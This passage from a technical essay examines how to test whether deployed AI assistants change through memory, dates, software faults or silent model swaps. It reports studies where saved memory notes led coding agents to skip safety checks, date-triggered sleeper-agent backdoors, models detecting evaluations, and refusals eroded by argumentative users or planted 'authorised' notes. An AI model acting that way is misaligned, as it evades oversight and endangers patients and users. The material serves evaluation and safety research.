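- a doctor's question, which the software writes to the log, leaves the system in a state that looks like the one before it.

If all three hold, deleting any number of doctors' questions from the history never changes a later answer. Rushby's machines are deterministic, but the reasoning also applies to systems with randomness if "the same answer" means the same distribution of answers.

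The engineer can complete the proof without understanding the neural network, because with fixed weights they only have to show that the model receives the same text. However, the third condition fails as soon as the assistant saves a note that a later search can return.

*PerMIT* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to agents with memory. Its machine-checked theorems compare two runs with the same user input and random outcomes but arbitrarily different untrusted memory contents. The model that can use tools receives untrusted memories only as opaque labels, while a separate model without tools searches them. Their contents reach the tool-using model only after a confirmation step. Mistakes are still possible because the check on sensitive commands covers the exact text but not its purpose, so a value the user typed for one task could pass the check in another.

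### Two copies, two histories

Most assistants with memory are supposed to let the past affect their answers, so it is useful to know how large the effect is. This is fairly easy to measure in software. The tester makes two copies of the assessed system, gives them different histories, and makes their stores read-only. The tester then sets both clocks to the same date and gives each copy the same probes in new sessions. The system passes if the difference between the answers is within the tolerance.

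Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this design and also shuffled the order of the earlier interactions. They found that the rise in violations came mainly from the accumulated content and much less from its order. If that holds for other systems, testers can vary the content of histories and worry less about their order.

Here is an invented case. One copy of the hospital assistant has spent a month on ordinary ward questions, and the other has spent it with users who argued whenever it refused. The safety team then sends each copy the same 500 requests that it ought to refuse. The first copy refuses 460 of them, or 92%, and the second 400, or 80%. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

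$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.12 \pm 0.042,$$

or about 8 to 16 points. If the tolerance is 5 points, the assistant has failed, since the whole interval lies above 5. If the tolerance is 20, it has passed. If it is 10, the test has not settled the matter and the team needs more probes. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. An analysis that pairs each answer with the other copy's answer to the same request would usually give a narrower interval.

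Showing that nothing has changed takes more testing than showing that something has. If both copies had refused 92% of the probes, the interval for the difference between them would have been about 3.4 points either side of zero, too wide to show that the difference was within a tolerance of 2 points. The team would need about 1,400 probes per copy to show that.

The calculation also leaves out chance variation in the notes. Two copies with identical histories can write different notes, which might account for some of the 12 points. Running several copies for each history would show how much this variation contributes. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran 120 sessions per model to form the notes for their main experiment.

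An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose one copy refuses all questions about weapons and 84% of those about drugs, while another refuses 84% of those about weapons and all of those about drugs. If the topics are equally common, both copies refuse 92% overall. The definition compares answers probe by probe, which shows the difference but requires many repeats of each probe.

The choice of what to count also matters. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) tested one agent with an empty memory and with six frozen memories. Loading a memory changed the agent's move in 59.8% to 78.2% of situations, more than sampling variation could explain, but the share of legal moves that passed did not improve in any of 12 comparisons. An evaluator who measured only that share would have missed that most moves changed.

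The definition covers every pair of histories, but a tester can try only a few, so it helps to choose histories that are likely to shift the system's behaviour in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues had some users ask for kindness after a painful event, and others describe how uncritical feedback had harmed them. Each model wrote notes on these conversations and then judged unrelated work in new sessions. With the kindness notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21% without memory. With the other notes, Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A tester who tried only one kind of user, or mixed both kinds together, could easily underestimate how much experience can change the system's behaviour.

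### Bounding the effect of one interaction

A guarantee could cover all histories at once if the supplier could limit how much any single interaction changes the answers. Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, sets this kind of limit. As *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) defines it, adding one person's entry to a database may change the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (2011) brought the idea close to Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference by defining "differential noninterference" for systems that answer a series of questions.

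For a deployed assistant, the entries are interactions. If $h$ and $h'$ differ in that one of them contains a single extra interaction, the bound is

$$P(y \in S \mid h, x, d, c) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(y \in S \mid h', x, d, c)$$

for every probe and every set $S$ of answers, with either history on the left. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one interaction can raise the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of 1.01 at most, which sounds reassuring.

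The trouble is that interactions add up. An assistant that has had 500 of them is 500 steps from a fresh copy, and each step can multiply the probability by $e^{0.01}$. Together they can multiply it by

$$\left(e^{0.01}\right)^{500} = e^{5} \approx 148.$$

*Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a general rule, called group privacy, that if two databases differ in $c$ entries, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most $e^{c\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 per interaction, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1% at assessment could rise to nearly 15% after 500 interactions without the supplier breaking its guarantee. After about 700, the bound allows almost any probability. Two copies of the system that have each had 500 unrelated interactions are 1,000 steps apart, so their probabilities of giving the same answer could differ by a factor of about 22,000. These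 are upper limits, and a real system may change far less.

Much of the assistant's data has changed, so a well-known tighter result about many outputs from the same data does not help here. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) explains that when someone runs many private analyses, the total privacy loss can grow more slowly than the number of analyses.

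According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), further processing of a differentially private result cannot undo its protection. An operator who adds enough noise while training on users' corrections would therefore not have to analyse what the model does with them afterwards.

That suits training on thousands of people's data much better than it suits personal memory. When the cardiologist asks for doses in a table, that one request should change the answers a lot. Raising the chance of a table from 5% to 95% multiplies it by 19, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.9, nearly 300 times the value above. A system with a small $\varepsilon$ could not usefully remember her preference.

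### Learning as a search that may stop

The two-history test does not show whether a system is still changing. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines agents that never stop learning, and its definition also makes precise what it means for an agent to have stopped.

In their theory an agent is simply a function $\lambda$ that takes a history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action. A basis is any non-empty set of agents. A learning rule $\sigma$ looks at the history and picks a member of the basis to act next. The basis generates an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, so that

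$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

for every history that can occur. An ordinary neural network in training is the standard example. Each member of the basis is one setting of the weights, and the learning rule is the training method that moves from one setting to the next.

An agent reaches the basis if, after some history $h$, it behaves like a single member $\lambda_B$ for good:

$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh')$$

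for every possible continuation $h'$. The agent has then stopped searching. If the basis generates an agent that never reaches it, Abel and colleagues call the agent a continual learner relative to that basis.

They prove that any agent can be described as searching some basis that doesn't contain it. If the histories that can occur are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one agent can copy the original on the even-numbered histories and act differently on the odd ones, while a second agent does the opposite. Switching between the two at the right moments reproduces the original exactly. The same construction works with three or more agents, so there are infinitely many such bases.

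Whether the agent is still learning therefore depends on the basis. A machine that alternates between printing A and B, ignoring everything around it, is a continual learner if the basis consists of "always print A" and "always print B", because it switches between them at every step forever. If the basis instead consists of "alternate, starting with A" and "alternate, starting with B", the machine is already a member of the basis, so its search is complete from the start.

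There is also no general procedure for determining whether an agent will ever stop. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. The proof has an environment run a program one step at a time and show the agent its progress. The agent reports "not yet" until the program finishes and "halted" from then on. The basis contains only the agent that always reports "halted". The first agent reaches this basis if and only if the program finishes, so a procedure that could always determine whether an agent reaches a basis would solve the halting problem.

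This result leaves room for some guarantees, because it rules out only a method that works for all agents in all environments. Abel and colleagues expect that some special cases are decidable. An agent with fixed weights and no store that it can read is an easy one. The researchers also mention variants of their definition that cover finite histories or require only approximate agreement. A guarantee might be that for the next 90 days an assistant will stay within some tolerance of the version that the assessors tested. This is decidable, but hard to check because there are so many possible histories.

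A guarantee should also require that the assistant has settled down in the history that actually happened, because patients need to know this. That is stricter than the definition of reaching a basis, which an agent meets if it settles down after at least one possible history, however unlikely.

### One agent under two bases

Suppose an agent has fixed weights and a store that it keeps adding to. Let the first basis be every possible map from the latest message to a distribution of replies. Abel and colleagues prove that this basis can generate any agent. The agent switches maps whenever a new note would make it answer the same message differently. If such notes can always arrive, it never settles on one map, so it is a continual learner. Tablan and colleagues similarly describe their bank agents as frozen-weights agents that learn continually, because only the memory store carries anything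 from one attempt to the next.

The other basis is every possible setting of the weights, each with the same memory software built in. A member of this basis already reads and writes notes, so its replies depend on the whole history. Our agent's weights never change, so it is the same member throughout, and on this view it never searched. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they call such an agent a frozen novice that starts every session with the same competence.

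The two sides can therefore agree about everything the agent does. Leaving the basis unstated in a guarantee is more dangerous when it is the weight basis, because an agent that has stopped searching that basis can still give very different answers after different histories. The table applies both bases and the two-history test to the hospital's six cases, assuming that each change affects at least some answers.

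| Case | Has it learned, by the two-history test in a new session? | Does it switch between maps from message to reply? | Does it switch between weight settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly training on corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saved note of a preference | Yes, on probes from the cardiologist's account | Yes | No |
| New guidelines | Only if the history includes edits by staff | Yes | No |
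| Own answers in the index | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction within one conversation | No | Yes, until the conversation ends | No |
| New date | No | No, if the message includes the date | No |

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could call their definition empty, since a change of basis can reverse the result. They conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence will depend on some chosen reference object. They also argue that the choice is not really arbitrary in practice, because designers work with networks of a certain size and need efficient training methods, and these constraints suggest a natural basis.

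The conjecture is plausible, and the dependence it describes resembles that of speed on a frame of reference. The argument from practice is weaker when two parties have different interests. The supplier's constraints favour the weights as the basis, while a doctor sees only messages and replies and would naturally choose the maps between them. Requiring the smallest possible basis does not settle the choice, since Abel and colleagues use the two pairs of A-and-B printers to show that there can be more than one, so whoever writes the guarantee has to name the basis.

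### Plasticity

Two years later, several of the same researchers proposed a measure that needs no basis. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the amount of information, in bits, that flows from its observations to its actions. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

For a guarantee, the observations of interest come first and the answers later. If the observations $O$ run from step 1 to step $m$ and the actions $A$ from step $m+1$ to step $n$, the definition becomes

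$$\max_{e}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} I\big(O_{1:m};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}\big).$$

Each term is the number of bits by which the early observations reduce uncertainty about an action, given the agent's previous actions. The maximum is over a chosen set of environments $e$. Plasticity is positive if the observations ever help to predict an action, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a doctor tells the assistant either to use tables or to use prose, with equal probability, and the assistant replies "Noted" in both cases. Later the doctor asks for a dose. The plasticity is 1 bit if the assistant always follows the instruction, about 0.53 bits if it does so 90% of the time, and zero if it ignores the instruction.

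The measure gives a sensible result for the machine that alternates between printing A and B. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent whose actions depend only on the length of its history has zero plasticity, whichever basis is used. The two-history test is cruder here, because a chatbot would count as having learned if the service moved every user to a cheaper model after 50 questions, whatever the questions were.

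But plasticity is an average, so it can understate a rare danger. If 99% of doctors ask for tables and 1% for prose, the perfectly obedient assistant's plasticity falls from 1 bit to 0.08, even though the rare request still changes the answer completely. If every doctor asks for tables, plasticity falls to zero because the request is never uncertain. Taking the maximum over many environments fixes this, provided that the rare request is common in at least one of them. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) works with one agent in one environment, which simplifies the mathematics but loses that protection.

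Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, meaning the environment's power to influence the agent. A deployed assistant's environment includes its users, so a guarantee that the assistant does not learn is also a guarantee about how much its users can influence it. Many researchers in the field instead want agents that keep learning. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, require agents that learn continually while managing risk to have a version of plasticity that is positive infinitely often.

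### Changes that no probe brings out

A system can store something that affects its behaviour in only a few situations, as the rats knew the maze but showed it only when food appeared. The definition covers this because it refers to every probe, but a test that samples probes can miss it. If a stored note changes the answers to one question in a thousand, 500 random probes will miss the change about 61% of the time, and a tester needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of asking at least one affected question.

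Testers who can guess where a change will show can do better than random probes, but they may guess wrong. In the main experiment of Liang and colleagues, a user tells a coding agent not to keep asking for confirmation during small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent saves a note. In a new session, the agent gets a simulated high-stakes task where it ought to check with the user or run a safety check first. Without memory, the agents skipped the check in fewer than 1% of runs. With their notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. The chores were all about code, but the effect was about as large in scenarios from everyday life, so a safety team that tested only coding tasks would have missed it there.

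Reading the notes is not enough to find such changes. A judging model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, but the ratings did not consistently predict how often an agent later acted unsafely. When the agents had only the raw transcript of the earlier session and no notes, the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, because they drew too broad a lesson from an accurate record.

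A monitor can check for some of these effects while the system is in use, with every real question serving as a probe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that compares each question with the memories retrieved for it, before the model answers. For instance, it checks for a memory about a different person from the one in the question. On new test questions, it caught 97.0% of the violations that memory would have caused in one setting and 98.4% in another. It depends on the danger being visible in the retrieved text, so it would probably be worse at spotting a harmless-looking note about confirmations.

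A guarantee can also avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that behaviour change. Abel and colleagues mention a version of plasticity that measures how much observations affect the agent's internal state instead of its actions. This would count every hidden note and every log entry that nothing reads.

### When an agent reads its own page

A system's past output can also return to it as input. Suppose the hospital assistant summarises a guideline for the hospital's public website and gets a dose wrong. Two months later its web search finds the page, and it repeats the error to a nurse. The supplier stored none of this itself, and the search result was part of the assistant's present input. Has the assistant's past affected its answer?

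The result of a two-history test depends on what the tester holds fixed. For example, a web page may exist in only one of the two histories. If both copies of the system receive identical search results, the page appears for both or for neither, and the test finds no difference. If each copy searches the web as its own history left it, only one finds the page. The first design measures the influence of past experience through the system itself, and the second adds its influence through the outside world. Goguen and Meseguer faced the same choice in 1982, when they acknowledged that users can get information by routes outside the computer but left those routes out of their model.

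Plasticity is a poor measure for detecting this kind of loop because it excludes information already contained in the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to write 5 mg or 50 mg in its summary, and always repeats what it finds on the page. Its later outputs then depend on that first random choice. But the page contains only what the assistant wrote, so someone who knows its earlier actions learns nothing more from the page, and the measured plasticity is zero. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment with no randomness of its own. The two-history test can detect the loop if the histories include outputs. The tester gives one copy a past in which it wrote 5 mg and the other a past in which it wrote 50 mg.

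If the hospital controls the website, it makes sense to treat the page as a store and give each copy in the test its own version of the site. Nobody can do that for the whole web or for the page's readers. A journalist might quote the wrong dose in an article that the assistant finds next year, and nurses who have read the page might start asking different questions. The hospital can still keep a list of what the assistant publishes, remove those pages from the assistant's search results, and require an editor to approve anything the assistant writes before it goes online.

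## Changes in behaviour that involve no learning

A system's answers can change even when its past has no influence on them. In the hospital's sixth case, the assistant starts answering some questions differently on 1 January, although nobody has altered it and it has stored nothing. Similarly, a spreadsheet cell that calculates a patient's age from a birth date and today's date can show 64 one day and 65 the next, with the same formula and no record of what it showed before.

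Refusals can depend on the calendar in the same way. Let $r(x,d)$ be the probability that a system refuses a harmful request $x$ on date $d$, and suppose that

$$r(x,d)=\begin{cases}0.98 & \text{if } d \text{ is before 1 July,}\\ 0.70 & \text{from 1 July onwards.}\end{cases}$$

The function is the same in January and in July. If someone sets the system's clock back to June, the 98% returns without anyone deleting a note or restoring a file. This is a triggered change, meaning that a fixed system behaves differently because its current input is different, much as a bird responds to longer days.

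A language model has no clock, so it has to be given the date. Its weights encode only roughly when its training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gave models the words "In [year] there" for years from 1950 to 2050 and checked the tense of the words they predicted next. Across 13 models, the present year implied by those tenses was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data. If a model relied on its weights alone, it would keep treating that year as the present for as long as people used it.

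A deployed model can receive the current date as text in its input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that the software shipped with many recent open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, writes a date above the user's message, almost always the current one. Suppliers can also add the date on their own servers. Qwen3's standard template contains no date, but *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave the correct date when accessed through the commercial service OpenRouter with no instructions and no internet access.

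### Dates, cues, software and chance

Like the date, the operator's instructions, the user's location and the topic of the request can all change a model's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the instructions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam varied as much as it did across the days of a year. Changing the user's stated location had a similar effect. Models can also respond to signs of a test without learning anything. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models remarked in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real ones.

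The supplier can also change the software or hardware around the model. New instructions that users never see, a different chip, a limit on how long the model reasons or a bug in the code that picks each word can change the answers while the weights stay the same. This is not a triggered change, because the system as a whole is no longer fixed. It is not learning either, unless the system's experience caused it.

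Finally, answers vary by chance. The model produces probabilities and the software draws from them, so a fixed system can refuse a request at nine o'clock and grant it at ten. If it refuses with probability 0.9 each time, two attempts give different decisions with probability

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

A tester who sends the system 100 such requests once in January and once in July should expect about 18 of the decisions to differ, even though the refusal rate is 90% in both months.

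Engineers can remove the random draw by making the software always take the most probable word. Small differences remain because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests a server processes together. In the experiments by Zahran and colleagues, changing only the number of requests processed together flipped 4.2% of test items between right and wrong. With the date and the whole configuration fixed, reruns gave identical text. A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot fix the configuration, so must measure the noise.

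The simplest measurement is to run the same test twice without changing anything. Zahran and colleagues tested two models that reason before answering and found that rerunning the test on the same date, with the requests in a different order, changed 8% to 9% of decisions about whether to refuse. Switching between ordinary dates changed 10% to 14%, so the date itself seems to account for little of the change.

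### Varying the history and the date separately

The two-history test gives copies of a system different histories and compares them on the same date. Repeating the comparison on a second date distinguishes learning from a date trigger. The tester needs a fresh copy, exactly as the assessors approved it, and a used copy that has done months of work. Each copy answers the same probes twice, with its clock set once to January and once to July.

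The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each of three invented assistants refuses. The calendar assistant has a date trigger and stores nothing. The worn-down assistant has saved notes from users who argued with its refusals, and the notes make it more lenient straight away. In January, the delayed assistant saved a note of a user's claim that a new policy would permit certain answers from 1 July.

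| Assistant | Fresh, January | Fresh, July | Used, January | Used, July | Has it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 98 | 70 | 98 | 70 | No |
| Worn-down | 98 | 98 | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Delayed | 98 | 98 | 98 | 70 | Yes |

Ordinary monitoring cannot distinguish these cases. A hospital that tests its assistant on approval in January and again in July is comparing a fresh system in January with a used one in July, and the rate falls from 98% to 70% in all three rows. The two middle columns distinguish the cases, but getting those figures requires running the approved copy with a July date and the used copy with a January date.

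For any date $d$, the effect of the assistant's history on its refusal rate $R$ is

$$H(d) = R(\text{fresh}, d) - R(\text{used}, d).$$

$H$ is zero on both dates for the calendar assistant and 28 points on both dates for the worn-down assistant. For the delayed assistant, it is zero in January and 28 points in July. With 500 probes in each run, the 95% interval for the 28-point difference extends about 4 points either side, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

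Unlike the calendar assistant, the delayed assistant has learned, because its history affects its behaviour on at least one date. Its behaviour changes on 1 July even though nothing enters its store that day, but the date alone does not cause the change. A fresh copy that goes through 1 July still refuses 98% of the requests. The difference in July comes from the note, which a user supplied.

A tester who tried both copies only in January, or every day from January to June, would have found 98% for both and passed the assistant. A tester who had only the used copy and tried both dates would see 98% and 70%, exactly as for the calendar assistant, and would mistakenly attribute the drop to the date alone. The supplier might then spend weeks looking for a fault in the model when deleting a note would have fixed the problem.

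All four runs should take place on the same servers within the same few days, using simulated dates, because waiting until July would also introduce every software change made since January. The simulated date has to reach every part of the system that can reveal the date, including search results and file timestamps. If the used copy did its work between January and June, setting its clock back to January leaves it with notes dated in the future, which are themselves a strange cue. A cleaner method is to run a few hundred simulated sessions dated early January, copy the resulting system and move one copy's clock forward.

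Testing on two dates will also miss a trigger that is active only at some other time. If the system misbehaves on just one day of the year, twelve tests on different dates have a 97% chance of missing it. Testing every date is feasible for software, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did it for all of 2024. For part of their study, Zahran and colleagues reduced the work by ranking all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 by how far each one shifted a model's output, then scoring only the most unusual. This works as a first pass, but the dates that change the wording most are not always the ones that do harm. Some dates changed a Mistral model's output a great deal without significantly reducing its accuracy.

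### Models that react to dates

By 2024, researchers had shown that a real language model can have a trigger like the calendar assistant's. Zahran and colleagues cite two papers from that year, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues and *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* by Price and colleagues, as evidence that training can turn a date into a trigger. As the second title suggests, the trigger can be news of an event as well as a date written in the context. Such a model can pass every test before the date and fail afterwards, even with fixed weights and an empty store. Comparing hashes would confirm that it is the model the assessors tested, but would not reveal the trigger.

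Later work found that the date also affects ordinary models, which nobody deliberately trained to respond to a trigger. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and varied only the date. Between two dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall scores changed less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points, because about as many answers improved as got worse.

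Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of nine models on its best and worst dates of 2024 and found gaps of up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. These gaps are between the extremes of a whole year, so a typical pair of dates would differ by much less. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025. Its scores varied by up to 4% across the days, but running each test twice on the same day always gave the same score.

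None of this resembles the invented fall from 98% to 70%. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a date that raised a model's score on one set of questions was as likely as not to lower it on another. Changing the date mostly altered low-confidence answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 42% to answers that varied with the date, and 84% to those that did not. The date seems to have a small effect, mainly deciding near-ties.

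Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than the number of requests processed together, while Zahran and colleagues found that a one-day change flipped about as many answers as a change in that number. This slight disagreement probably comes from the measures, since the first group looked at the spread of scores over a year and the second counted individual answers. Both findings imply that a system can still meet a guarantee about average accuracy after a change of date that makes it violate a guarantee about each answer.

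Refusals were more stable on ordinary dates. When Zahran and colleagues gave the models safe requests that resemble harmful ones, no date in 2024–2026 significantly changed how many they refused, but far-off dates did. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9% of the safe requests on its usual date and 24% to 31% on certain dates in the distant past or future. On other tests, the search for damaging dates found one in the year 3846 that lowered the same model's accuracy by 36.5 percentage points, mostly because the model refused to answer, sometimes after objecting that the year was 3846. A hospital's system would not encounter that date unless its clock were wrong, but the result shows how much a fixed model's behaviour can change when a few characters in its context change.

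Attacks that get past a model's refusals were more fragile. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had made the small model Llama-3.2-3B comply with harmful requests on one date, and retried them on eight other ordinary dates. Between 68% and 85% still worked on each date. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. Because the researchers had selected prompts that worked on the original date, some were bound to fail after almost any small change, so the failures do not show that the model was safer on the other dates. An assessor who retries a known attack a week later and sees it fail could easily conclude that the supplier had repaired the model, or that the model had learned from the first attempt, when only the date had changed.

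Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used testing tools and found that none fixed the date by default. They recommend fixing the date, recording it and reporting it with the results. This makes a test repeatable, but if an assessor fixes the date at 1 September, the result is reproducible only for that date. A guarantee also has to cover the dates on which people will use the system.

### When the serving software fails

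In August 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three overlapping bugs in its infrastructure:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how the company shared out traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.
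- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.
- New code for picking words, released at about the same time, exposed a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the chips). The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

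The postmortem describes no change to the weights, so comparing weight hashes would presumably have found nothing. Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the servers that answer users.

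These faults also show why the history-by-date test needs simulated dates. Someone who tested a fresh copy and a used copy on 20 August and again on 30 August might have found that both had got worse. The result would look exactly like the calendar assistant's, even though the date did not cause the change.

Changes that a company makes on purpose can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers complaints about its programming agent in spring 2026. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster, and users found it less intelligent. In April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing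 it.

The lower reasoning setting complicates the claim that such changes involve no learning. Anthropic restored the old default because users complained, so their experience with the agent did change how it later behaved. But engineers read the complaints and decided to make the change, just as the librarian adds a page after the hospital assistant gets a dose wrong. This matters for a guarantee because a person could have decided otherwise and the decision has a date and an owner, which would not be true if a supplier reacted to complaints automatically.

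A hidden change can also affect only certain topics, so a tester who doesn't ask about those topics would see no difference. According to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Anthropic applied unannounced safeguards for two days in June 2026 to some requests about building advanced language models. The possible methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. The safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic, and users saw no warning. The company dropped them on 10 June and has since called them a mistake.

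### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started the best-known dispute about a changing AI service. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on tasks that included deciding whether a number is prime after reasoning step by step. On that task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many people already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took the paper as proof.

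In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested both models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither model could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

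The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from a later test in which Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites. The 84.0% score seems to contradict the reply, since a model that only guesses should score about 50%, but the two sets of composites were very different. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas about 95% of the composites in the range they used have such a factor. The March model may well have recognised the easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed at the hard ones.

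The June model also no longer reasoned step by step when told to. Its average answer was 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. Without the instruction to reason, even the March model had scored only 59.6%. This fits the view that the June model's behaviour had changed more than its ability, though products that relied on the old behaviour were affected either way. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said it is very hard to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

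Neither side was measuring learning in use. Both dated versions were available at the same time, so the comparison was between two models, and each could have stayed exactly as it was when released. OpenAI had replaced one with the other under the same product name. Developers could stay with a dated version, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept each one available for only a few months.

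### Counters and slow triggers

Suppose the hospital assistant's serving software counts sessions and, after the thousandth, adds an instruction to answer briefly. Suppose also that the assistant refuses less often when its answers are shorter. The fresh copy refuses 98% of harmful requests on both dates and the used copy refuses 70%, the same result as for the worn-down assistant. But the counter stores nothing about what anyone said, so any thousand sessions would have had the same effect.

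To check whether the content of the sessions matters or only their number, the tester gives a third copy a thousand sessions on completely different subjects. If it behaves like the other used copy, only the amount of use matters, and its plasticity, in the sense of Abel and colleagues, is zero. The hospital should still treat the change as learning for its approval, because use has changed the assistant from the version it tested, and starting a new session does not restore that version. The distinction matters for the repair, because resetting a counter is much easier than finding which of a thousand conversations caused the problem.

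Claude Code had a bug in spring 2026 that worked rather like a counter. Anthropic had meant the software to clear an agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of that session, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The pause triggered the bug regardless of what the conversation contained. The effects ended with the session, so a two-history test that puts its probes in new sessions would have missed them.

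When requests were misdirected in August 2025, a wrong server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so a user who got one poor answer could expect more. Earlier answers therefore helped to predict later ones without causing them, because the same server produced both. A tester who only compares users' records could mistake this for learning. The tester can avoid the mistake by running copies of the system, choosing each copy's history and controlling which server it uses.

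A trigger can also need many sessions before it has any effect. For example, the assistant might relax a refusal only when its search returns 20 notes in which staff described themselves as authorised. If one session in ten leaves such a note, collecting 20 takes about 200 sessions. After 50 sessions, a used copy would still refuse 98% of the requests, on every date, and no single note would make any difference. After 500 sessions, it would refuse 70%.

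This is a triggered change in the model, because its weights are fixed and anyone could produce the same effect by pasting 20 such notes into the context of a fresh copy. It is learning in the system as a whole, because the system wrote the notes during its own sessions. If the guarantee covers a year of use, the used copy needs about a year's worth of sessions, which software can run in days. A test that only added sessions or only moved the date forward would miss a trigger that needs both many sessions and a later date.

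### A model that the supplier replaces silently

Suppose that in May the supplier replaces the assistant's model with a newer one, keeps the product's name and tells nobody. Every note and document stays the same. The assistant's refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests falls from 98% in January to 70% in June.

Whether the test counts this as learning depends on which copy the tester treats as fresh. If it is an archived copy from January, with the old model, it refuses 98% on both dates and the used copy refuses 70%, the same result as for the worn-down assistant. If it is the present product with an empty store, both copies contain the new model and refuse 70%, so history appears to make no difference. The tester can resolve this by varying the model as a third factor, running the old model with the notes from use and the new model without them. If the old model still refuses 98%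 and the new one refuses 70%, replacing the model caused the change.

This would count as learning under the simplest form of the weight definition. Under a definition that requires experience to be the cause, it would count only if the supplier had trained the new model on the hospital's own conversations, and the hospital would need the supplier's training records to find out.

A supplier can therefore keep a promise that the assistant does not learn from its users even if the refusal rate falls by 28 points because of the date, a line in a hidden prompt, a faulty server or a different model. A hospital that needs its September results to hold in March has to ask for limits on these other changes as well as on learning.

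## How regulators separate fixed systems from learning ones

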